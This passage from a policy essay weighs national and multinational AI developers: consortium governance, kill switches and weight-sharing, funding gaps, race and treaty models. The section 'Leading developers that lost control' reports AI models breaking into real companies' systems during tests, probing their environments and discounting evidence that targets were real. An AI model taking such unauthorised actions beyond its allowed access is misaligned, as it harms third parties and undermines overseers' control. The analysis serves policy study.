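Brookings proposes a middle option in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the largest training runs, along with computing power, testing and some data. Companies, universities and governments would then build their own products on the common models. Brookings thinks a credible effort, focused on robots and industry more than chatbots, would need several hundred billion dollars over several years.

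A joint project does not by itself settle who would vote or hold the weights. The safest arrangement for members would be for each to hold a full copy of the weights. If the government hosting the data centre seized the machines, the others would still have a working model. A country that left would keep the current model and lose only its successors. The drawback is that the weights could be stolen from many more places.

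The consortium's chips would still come from Nvidia, so Washington could restrict them. Brookings suggests buying chips jointly and keeping a stockpile, which would help for a few years.

### Intelsat and weighted votes

The best-developed proposal for a project with the United States copies Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members bought shares and voted in proportion to them. Under the temporary agreements, the American company Comsat began with about 61 percent. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40 percent of the votes. Rose Hadshar discussed the model on Forethought's podcast as a way to treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project.

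MacAskill's note includes a draft treaty. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and agree not to let anyone else on their territory carry out the largest training runs without approval. Each member would invest money and receive a share of the profits.

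| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members and companies | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Major decisions include choosing the developer, deciding when to deploy a model, releasing its weights and setting limits on its behaviour, such as a ban on loyalty to one country or person.

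The rule about founding members matters more than the votes. Six of the nine founding members must agree to a major decision, so any four allies could block one, even though all eight together hold only 15 percent of the votes. But MacAskill's draft treaty leaves this rule out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The treaty also lets companies buy non-voting shares. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and those shares were excluded from the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision alone.

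The list of major decisions has another gap because it covers deployment but not what the project does with a model beforehand. A government that controlled the majority could therefore direct an unreleased model's research without asking its allies.

MacAskill would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, for example by a method called Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose six of the nine must agree to unlock the model. The project hides the key *s* in a polynomial with five random coefficients,

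*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₅*x*⁵,

and gives member number *i* the value *f*(*i*). Six values are enough to work out the polynomial and so the key. With the arithmetic done in a suitable finite number system, five values reveal nothing. This protects a stored model well. It does much less for a model in use, because the chips have to work with readable weights, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States.

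For that reason, MacAskill would also give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. He admits that the United States might refuse. In a milder version, each member would own some of the chips and could destroy only those, but a country with 2 percent of the chips could not stop much.

MacAskill lists shared costs, foreign researchers and a guaranteed supply of chips as reasons the United States might make concessions to other countries, and thinks allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or start their own "Airbus for AGI". He expects such a project mainly if American leaders come to believe that an intelligence explosion is near, which he considers the less likely case. Since he first wrote the note, he has also grown more doubtful that the project is desirable, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies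 to solve alignment.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, would give allies less formal power. In his 2024 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading Western companies. He bases it on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States with money and parts from allies. The allies' contributions determine how much technology they receive and when.

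Belfield considered consensus, one vote per country and weighted votes, and thought each risked deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expects Washington to make the decisions after notifying and consulting the other countries. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Allies could use the models through an online service, or licensed bodies in their countries could hold copies of the weights under supervision.

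The project would start with one pilot model and grow if that went well. Chipmakers would later sell their best chips to it first, and perhaps to nobody else, so that private developers would have to join or work with smaller models. Belfield admits this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He replies that rising costs are already leaving only a few companies at the frontier, and that several democracies would debate the project in public. He also thinks a leader would find it harder to plan a surprise attack with advanced AI if allies and companies had to know about it.

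These are reasonable points against a secret project run by one government, but they are weaker as a defence of the allies' position. Belfield relies on the allies' ability to complain and to leave, but a country that left would lose access to the new models and could not take the cluster with it. As he notes, Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and after the war the United States denied them the bomb.

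### A project for every country

A global project would include the United States and China. Scientific projects offer precedents, such as the fusion reactor ITER, whose members include both countries and Russia. Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese AI project is neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics and each side would fear theft.

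Voting would be just as difficult. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had one vote, 129 of them could outvote the rest, including both superpowers, by two to one. The superpowers would presumably demand a veto, and either could then stop the work. MacAskill's treaty takes a small step toward including both superpowers by inviting China to buy shares. Even if China bought the entire 23 percent on offer, it could not block a major decision on its own.

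| | Middle powers only | MacAskill's Intelsat model | Belfield's partnership | Global project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Europe, Japan, South Korea, perhaps Britain and Canada | Nine founders, others may join | United States, allies, companies | All countries |
| **Money** | Public funds and industry | Shares | Governments, companies, investors | Unsettled |
| **Votes** | Unsettled | By shares, 52% American | Washington decides | Probably superpower vetoes |
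| **Weights** | A copy for each member would be safest | Divided among founders | In the United States, with licensed copies abroad | Unsettled |
| **Easiest way to leave** | Keep the current model | Stop investing, lose access | Stop contributing, lose access | Start a rival project |
| **Who could seize it** | The host country, though others keep copies | United States, unless kill switches work | United States | The host country |

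### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments have signed declarations and agreed to share supercomputers, but they are only starting to develop models together. At a summit in Montréal on 30 October, Canada and the European Union launched an "Alliance for the Future". Their *Joint Statement* (2026) commits them to work together on the technology beneath AI, including computing power, data and models. Canada also joined the body through which European countries buy supercomputers together, so Canadian researchers will be able to use JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful machines, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026).

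Most other joint plans are still only intentions. In *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (2026), Mark Scott counted three technology measures that had got past the proposal stage: the supercomputer membership, a digital trade agreement and a pact between competition authorities. None of them creates a shared AI model. Canada and its partners then issued a declaration on 9 November about making advanced AI safe and widely available (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

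The European Future AI Lab is the nearest thing to a CERN or an Airbus for AI. European countries have agreed to set it up with private companies to work on frontier models, starting in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Ursula von der Leyen had leaned towards spreading the use of AI instead of building frontier models, but after a summit in Dublin in November she said Europe needed €500 billion for computing power and its own top models. trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reports that she expects the money to come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget.

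Britain has concentrated on security. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work on AI security with France, Germany, Canada and other middle powers, and that this should not weaken its relationship with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged the government to help advance such cooperation. Testing models together could expose their developers' mistakes, but it would not give any country a model to fall back on. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that Britain and Canada, which both lack scale, work together on putting AI to use.

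### Would the money be enough?

Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, an average of more than $140 billion each. The most that middle powers could pool under their current plans is much less.

| Plan | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Up to seven EU gigafactories, public and private money | 35 |
| Noetra's chips, at the price South Korea expects to pay | 8 |
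| South Korea's frontier project, with matching private money | 7 |
| Britain's AI sovereignty plan | 1.5 |
| European Future AI Lab, initial funding | 1.2 |
| **Total** | **about 53** |

SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* gives the British figure of £1.1 billion. Most of these plans run for several years. If governments and companies spent the total over three years, they would spend nearly $18 billion a year, an eighth of what each of the five American companies spends on average.

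If training costs follow their recent trend, a consortium with an eighth of a leading developer's budget would be 11 to 13 months behind. South Korea's project alone, with a sixtieth of the leader's budget, would be 21 to 26 months behind. Pooling would therefore roughly halve the lag but not eliminate it.

This comparison is rough because the American companies' capital spending also pays for cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. The gigafactories, too, would serve European businesses as well as train models, so a joint developer would not get the whole $53 billion.

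Von der Leyen's €500 billion is an estimate of what Europe needs, not money it has. Spread over the next EU budget, from 2028 to 2034, it would be about $83 billion a year, or three-fifths of an average American company's spending in 2026. A developer with three-fifths of a leader's budget would be only about three months behind, but the American companies will probably spend far more by 2028.

### Slow decisions and quarrels over sites

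The EU's record suggests that agreeing on such a sum could take years. Its long-term budget requires unanimity, and new sources of revenue need ratification in every member state. In February 2025 the Commission announced €20 billion for gigafactories, but by July 2026 the tender offered up to €10 billion of public money and relied on private investors for the rest. On 30 November an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). At least four of those months will pass before the European Future AI Lab opens.

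MacAskill would answer that most decisions need only a simple majority, and that a slower project has advantages. He wants the developer to have room to pause for months during an intelligence explosion. The argument for slowness works only for a project without serious rivals, because a European consortium a year behind the leaders would slow down only itself.

Brookings blames much of Europe's delay on member states competing over sites, contracts and whose national champion should lead. Dividing the work among countries would settle some of these disputes but slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the chips were in different places. Seven gigafactories in seven countries might satisfy their governments but be poorly suited to training one large model. Belfield would choose one site and start with a pilot, as CERN did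 with successive accelerators, so that members could build trust before paying for larger machines. The F-35, his other model, became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

### Does American membership defeat the purpose?

Belfield's partnership would do little for a French or Korean official worried about another order like the one in June 2026, since the cluster would be American and the United States would make the final decision. MacAskill's project would protect allies better if they had the founding members' veto and working kill switches. He argues that without such a project, allies might face an American government that had built AGI alone, and that governments in a coalition watch one another because each fears losing power to the rest.

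The joint project would be a considerable improvement on a secret American programme, because nine governments would have access to the same records. But it would take away the allies' current ability to switch among several American developers, download Chinese models and pay for a developer of their own. MacAskill believes that most of the benefit comes from giving one project a monopoly, so his treaty would restrict the largest training runs of all its rivals. Hadshar and Davidson's warning about a single Western project applies here, because it would be easier to abandon the rules that protect the allies than to remove competitors.

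A consortium without the United States avoids this problem because it adds a developer and leaves the existing ones in place. Belfield thinks it could give US allies some bargaining power even if they never finished the project, because Washington would want to keep their chipmaking equipment and researchers on its side. He still calls it a second-best option, partly because he doubts that Britain or France would extend nuclear protection to Japan and South Korea if the United States withdrew its support.

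## The argument that more developers raise the risk of accidents and misuse

Even a consortium, if it replaced no existing developer, would add one more organisation that could lose control of a powerful model or let criminals copy it. The case for national developers depends on this added danger being smaller than the danger from concentrated power (premise 5). Critics doubt that it is, because each developer adds another chance of disaster, competition may make all developers less careful, and one government or company willing to go ahead is enough for a reckless release.

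### The arithmetic of many developers

Suppose each developer has a probability *p* of causing a disaster over some period, and that events at one developer have no bearing on the others. The chance that all *n* developers avoid disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 2 percent, that comes to about 6 percent for three developers and 18 percent for ten.

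The developers' risks overlap because they train models in similar ways and may all succeed or all fail at keeping them safe. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that today's safety methods do not work on very powerful models, and that each developer has a 20 percent chance of disaster if they don't work and no chance if they do. Each developer's overall risk is still 2 percent, but the chance that at least one of ten developers causes a disaster is 9 percent, compared with 18 percent if their risks were independent.

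Risk also differs between developers. In the table's last row, two leading developers each have a risk of 2 percent, and each additional developer, with a much weaker model, has a risk of 0.1 percent.

| Assumption | 1 developer | 3 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent each, independent | 2.0% | 5.9% | 18.3% |
| 2 percent each, but all depend on the same safety methods | 2.0% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
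| Two at 2 percent, the rest at 0.1 percent | 2.0% | 4.1% | 4.7% |

The last row favours national programmes because eight of them add less than one percentage point to the total risk, but this is true only while their models are weak. If all eight reached the frontier with less experience than the leaders and a risk of 5 percent each, the total would be 36 percent.

### Racing and safety

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but a new rival might also make the existing developers less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works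 with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If *μ* is large, capability matters more to winning than taking fewer precautions does. The teams' "enmity" *e* is 0 if they don't mind a rival's success and 1 if they think it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, so each expects to win with probability 1/*n*. By lowering its safety level slightly, by *ε*, a team raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, because the extra risk matters only if the team wins. Teams stop cutting corners when the two are equal, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*) and a chance of disaster of

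1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. With half as much enmity, the figures fall to 0, 33 and 60 percent.

If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to complete safety. More teams make a close runner-up more likely, so the danger again rises with *n*. But if each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

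The public version applies most directly to national developers, because their benchmark scores are usually public. Only the runner-up affects the leader's safety, so a developer known to be a year behind changes nothing, but one that draws level leaves the leader no room for caution. National rivalry could also raise *e*. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, feared that governments treating AI as an instrument of state power would favour military uses and cooperate less, creating the rivalry they were trying to guard against.

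Racing is less dangerous if luck plays a large part in who wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race that the more capable team wins only with some probability. When greater capability improves a team's chances only slightly, cutting corners gains it so little that the race is perfectly safe in their model. If losing teams can also contribute to the risk, weaker teams take more care, because their choices matter even if they lose, but every team bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. The second effect is larger, so the overall danger rises. This case is more realistic for national developers, which will probably lose the race but could still cause an accident.

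Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between AI companies to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the chance of catastrophe during this stage is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. Three racing labs complete the stage in 18 months. If a common rule limited how much compute each lab could spend on research, the stage would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent.

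Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the competition so that each of the three labs would spend half its compute on research. His figures illustrate how competition could work rather than forecast the risk. If an early arrival counts half as much towards winning, the risk with three labs falls from 75 to 49 percent. Gan also gives each added lab as much compute as the others, an amount no national programme can match. A third lab adds 22 percentage points to the risk and a fourth adds 6, but a fifth adds none because four labs already put as much compute into research as the model allows. The United States alone has at least three frontier developers, so a weak newcomer may make little difference to the race.

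Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about restraint. In their model, two firms race endlessly when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide their capabilities until they release a product. Armstrong and his colleagues found that knowledge of rivals raised the danger, so the two models' results conflict on openness.

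Experimental evidence is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people in a game where an unsafe move advanced a player by 1.5 steps and a safe one by 1. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people made unsafe moves. In later exploratory analyses, players took more risks after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, though this effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. If it also holds for governments, one whose programme is always behind would be constantly tempted to take unsafe shortcuts.

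### One willing actor is enough

Even developers that mean well and don't race each other can do harm, because the most optimistic one can act even when the others judge the action harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of agents who can each take some action, but would do so only if they judged it good for everyone. Each agent's estimate of the action's value contains a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, any one agent has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the action good. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is 50 percent with four agents and 82 percent with ten. Adding agents makes their average estimate more accurate, but it also tends to raise the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts.

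Bostrom and his colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 and thought they could do little harm.

The nearest equivalent in AI is publishing the weights of a dangerous model, which nobody can undo. Several national programmes publish weights as a matter of policy. However, the only agents that count are those who could publish a model more dangerous than those already freely available.

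As a remedy, Bostrom and his colleagues propose that everyone become more cautious as the number of possible actors grows. In one version of their model, an agent should act only if its estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, and 1 when there are four. The agents don't need to communicate, but the rule works only if all of them follow it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that lone actors already face strong pressure to conform, from tribal loyalty to lawsuits and prison. But those pressures act mostly on individuals, and a ministry that has spent hundreds of millions on a model is more likely to face pressure to release it.

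Governments may also judge the value of a release less accurately than the model assumes. According to Stanford FSI, debates about AI sovereignty have so far paid little attention to risks that cross borders, such as rogue AI agents and engineered diseases. An official who never considers those harms will consistently overestimate a release's value. Developers that ignore safety produce a similar result. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which a larger group of developers is more likely to include at least one that ignores safety, and that developer then wins.

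### Leading developers that lost control

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face did not know at first whose model had attacked it. OpenAI disclosed its role five days after Hugging Face reported the breach, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI also found evidence that its training had accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, as agents in one training run learned to probe and exploit their surroundings.

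The disclosure was one of several that summer. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three in which Claude had entered real systems belonging to three organisations. In its instructions, Anthropic had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but an outside testing partner had misconfigured it. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case and judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment and asked METR to investigate independently.

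Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

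Three cases in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that carried out 4,700 similar runs would have about a 10 percent chance of an incident, and one that carried out 47,000 would have about a 63 percent chance. But all three cases involved one partner's testing environment, so they were not independent. If several national developers hired the same testing firm, one mistake there could expose them all.

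Woodward and Rogoyski object to reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". They say the models pursued the goal they had been given, and the people running the test failed to enforce its limits. They regard containment as a discipline that any organisation can practise without owning a frontier model. This is somewhat reassuring for a small national developer, but the companies that failed at containment are among the richest and most experienced in the field. In the OpenAI, Anthropic and British cases, the testers had also deliberately weakened or removed the models' safeguards, so these incidents are stronger evidence about the dangers of testing than about the dangers of everyday use.

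### What anyone can download

Misuse depends on which models people who want to do harm can access. The best evidence is the July 2026 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the leading American models and with other open models. Of 41 browser flaws, the American leaders fully exploited about 20 and Kimi K3 none. The testers also gave marks for partial progress towards a working attack, and Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in June.

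The attack on the simulated company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one out of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The American models were tested without their usual safeguards, so the figures understate how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal compared with a commercial service.

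Moonshot later published the weights, TechInformed reports, so anyone with the hardware can now run the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two earlier Chinese open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI did not claim that open models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 browser attacks, which suggests that open models had not made that jump by July.

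### Marginal risk

A new model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models. A criminal who can download Kimi K3 gains almost nothing from a weaker national model. Most national models trail the best open models by a wide margin, so their marginal risk is close to zero.

A model that is weaker overall may still be better at one thing, such as writing convincing fraudulent messages in Korean or Arabic. Small improvements can also add up when developers keep overtaking one another. If ten releases in a row each make attacks 5 percent more effective than the last, attacks become 63 percent more effective in total, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor.

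There is a more serious exception if Chinese companies stop publishing their models, which is when a national developer is most valuable as a fallback. If that developer publishes its weights and keeps improving, its model will eventually be the best one that criminals can download. A government could avoid this by keeping the weights private, but then other countries could not run the model themselves.

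Accidents are different, because if a ministry connects a mediocre model to a power grid and the model fails, better models elsewhere do not reduce the damage. A downloaded model could fail in the same way, though, so most of that risk comes from the decision to connect a model to the grid.

### The dilemma of capability

These arguments pose a problem for supporters of national developers, because a model strong enough to check a frontier developer could also cause a disaster that endangers other countries.

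The dilemma does not apply equally to every way of checking power.

| Function | What it takes | Danger the national model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a supplier's terms | A model good enough for office work | Very little |
| Replace the supplier for cyber defence | A model near the frontier | Large |
| Expose hidden flaws or loyalties | Skilled testers and access to the supplier's model | Very little |
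| Penalise through courts, markets or chips | No model | None |
| Deter a stronger military | A model near the frontier | Large |

Refusing avoids the dilemma because the work it protects, such as translating letters and answering citizens' questions, requires no dangerous abilities. It also gives the leading developers no reason to cut corners, since a fallback model a year behind does not threaten their lead. Exposing mostly avoids the dilemma too, but testers of dangerous abilities must work with other developers' strongest models, and AISI's own incident happened during such a test.

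A government that replaces a frontier supplier for cyber defence still faces this dilemma. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that skill at reading code helps both defenders and attackers. A model able to repair every weakness in a country's power company software would also be able to find those weaknesses in other countries' software. The dilemma is therefore most serious for the protection that cyber defenders lost in June 2026.

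Developers could reduce the risk of misuse by making a model strong in some fields and weak in others. Leaving certain kinds of biological data out of training would do little harm to a model meant for tax offices. Separating ordinary programming from hacking is much harder, and programming is one of the main things customers want.

### Safety competition, diversity and defence

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more firms generally means more spending on speed and less on safety. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. The paper also argues that a national developer that puts safety first could make the race safer in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris (2026), which mentions Switzerland as a country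 with a similar approach, such a project would offer a safer path to the technology and encourage private rivals to be more careful.

Gan's model is less encouraging. In this model, when one lab slows down a little, its rivals also slow down only if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what each lab is worth without it. Otherwise they speed up. The prize must be more than three times that value with three labs and more than eight times with four, so influencing rivals by slowing down gets harder as the field grows. South Korea's programme is not a cautious entrant, since its target is performance. A developer far behind the leaders also has little influence on them, however careful it is.

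A different reply is that more developers will try more ways of making AI safe. If ten developers each had an independent 20 percent chance of finding a method that works, the chance of at least one finding it would be 89 percent. Critics who combine developers' chances of failure in this way should accept the same arithmetic for discoveries. But national developers are less varied than their number suggests, because most of those that named their starting point built on Meta's Llama. A good safety method also helps other developers only if they adopt it, while a disaster can harm people everywhere without anyone's agreement.

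The last reply is that AI also strengthens defenders. Hugging Face fought off OpenAI's models partly by using open-weight models, according to The Decoder. Willison considers the episode the strongest case so far that unequal access to good models makes it harder to secure software. AISI treats the lag of open models behind closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before criminals have equally strong tools.

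Having capable developers in more countries would help those defenders, particularly during another cut-off. But Hugging Face managed with models that anyone can download, and a national model weaker than those would not have helped it. Defence is also easier in software than elsewhere. A company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a vaccine against an engineered disease would take months to develop and manufacture.

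## Whether more national programmes make international agreements harder

Governments could reduce the risk of accidents and misuse by agreeing on rules for all developers, but each new national programme may add a government that has to agree. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that it would be very hard to stop people building AI far beyond human ability, partly because the number of builders was rising fast and the cost of building it was falling every year. They thought stopping everyone would therefore take something like global surveillance. All three were then leading OpenAI, one of the builders. Their argument applies to a complete stop, and milder agreements need far fewer signatories.

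### Who has to sign

Two countries are enough to start an incident-reporting agreement, in which members tell one another when an AI system escapes control or causes harm. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up such a hotline with China, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The hotline would work without South Korea, but if South Korea joined, Washington and Beijing would also hear about Korean accidents. National programmes therefore do little to hinder this kind of agreement, and their reports would make it more useful.

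Shared safety standards, such as rules for testing models and protecting their weights, also work when only some countries join, though less well. A developer that ignores them may win customers by moving faster, and an accident at that developer could hurt countries that followed the rules.

A cap is much more demanding, because it forbids anyone from training a model above a certain level. It works only if every state that could exceed it signs. If governments set a cap at the level of today's best models, the United States and China would have to sign, but most other countries' signatures would make no difference. A state with large data centres but no frontier developer, such as the United Arab Emirates, might also have to sign, because a developer banned from training such a model at home could try to train it there.

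### When a trailing programme could break a cap

The list of necessary signatories grows as training gets cheaper. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a programme has a share *s* of the compute needed to reach the cap today, and that need falls by a factor *a* each year, the programme can reach the cap after

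ln(1/*s*) / ln(*a*) years.

| Programme's share of the compute needed today | Need falls 3-fold a year | Need falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A third | 12 months | 3 months |
| A tenth | 25 months | 7 months |
| A thirtieth | 37 months | 10 months |
| A hundredth | 50 months | 13 months |

South Korea's frontier project will have at most about an eleventh of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American cluster described earlier. If a model at the cap needed all of Colossus 2, South Korea would become a necessary signatory between seven months and a little over two years after its chips arrived. This assumes that the programme learns every new method immediately and buys no more chips. Limits on AI research, which Barnett thinks a lasting cap would need, would delay that point.

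If governments capped AI capability by limiting compute, they would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady, and each reduction would constrain smaller programmes. A cap negotiated by two governments could therefore need the consent of five or ten a few years later.

### Why only four of ten states restrain themselves

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why large groups often fail to provide something that would benefit every member. Each member bears the full burden of its own contribution, receives only a small part of the resulting benefit, and gains from the others' contributions even if it makes none. Olson thought large groups usually needed selective incentives, meaning rewards only contributors receive.

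In the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett applied this problem to environmental treaties. No world government exists to force states to keep a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Suppose that each of ten states would lose 10 by restraining its AI development, and that each state's restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A state that acts alone has a net loss of 7. If *k* states restrain themselves, each of them gets 3*k* − 10 and each outsider gets 3*k*.

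| States that restrain themselves | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | no outsiders |

A coalition of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would quit too, and the state that left would get nothing instead of 2. A coalition of five is unstable because any member can leave, let the other four continue, and get 12 instead of 5. For the same reason, no outsider joins the four. Each of the ten states would gain 20 if all showed restraint, but any one of them could then get 27 by leaving.

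If more states had something to restrain, the treaty would still stand, but it would achieve a smaller share of the possible benefit. The number of states doesn't affect the size of the coalition, which is the smallest group whose members gain from their own restraint. With five states in the world, a coalition of four produces a total gain of 20 out of a possible 25. With ten states it produces 80 out of 200, and with twenty it produces 200 out of 1,000.

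AI differs from this example because the states are so unequal. A treaty between the United States and China alone would cover nearly all frontier development. Most other states would give up nothing by joining, since they have no developer to restrict. A government that starts a national programme has something to lose, such as the money it has invested or a company it has praised in public. This may matter more than the number of states, because it makes signing harder for governments that would otherwise have had little reason to refuse.

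Selective incentives, which are rewards available only to members, could outweigh the loss from joining. In the example, a state that joins always ends up 7 worse off than if it had stayed out, because it gives up 10 and gains 3 from its own restraint. A reward worth more than 7 would therefore lead every state to join. Belfield proposes such a reward in his "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries that follow an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, have between 6 and 59 each.

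Nearly every national programme runs on Nvidia chips, so an offer of chips in return for joining a treaty would be hard to refuse. This dependence weakens the programmes as counterweights, but it would make them easier to bring into a treaty. China would value the offer least because it makes its own chips.

### When one state can break the cap

In Barrett's example, each state's restraint helps a little. But a cap on very dangerous systems may be worthless unless everyone able to exceed it complies. Suppose ten states each get 30 if all comply and nothing if any state defects, and complying still lowers a state's payoff by 10. A state that trusts the others to comply then has no incentive to free-ride, because it gets 20 by complying and nothing by defecting.

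The problem is then trust, because a state that complies while another cheats loses 10 and achieves nothing. A state will comply only if it thinks the chance that all the others will comply is above one in three. With ten states, if each of the others has an independent 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all nine do is 39 percent. With twelve states it is 31 percent, so two more states are enough to make the cap collapse even if nobody wants to cheat. Good inspections could prevent this. If they raised each state's chance of complying to 99 percent, the chance that all eleven others complied would be about 90 percent.

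An agreement can also fail because a state gains more by cheating than by complying. If being the only state with stronger AI is worth 25 and complying is worth 20, a state does better by defecting, however much the states trust one another. A cap can strengthen the temptation to race because a state can get this advantage only when the others have stopped. A penalty worth more than 5, such as losing access to chips, would remove the temptation in this example if the other states detected the cheating in time.

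### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

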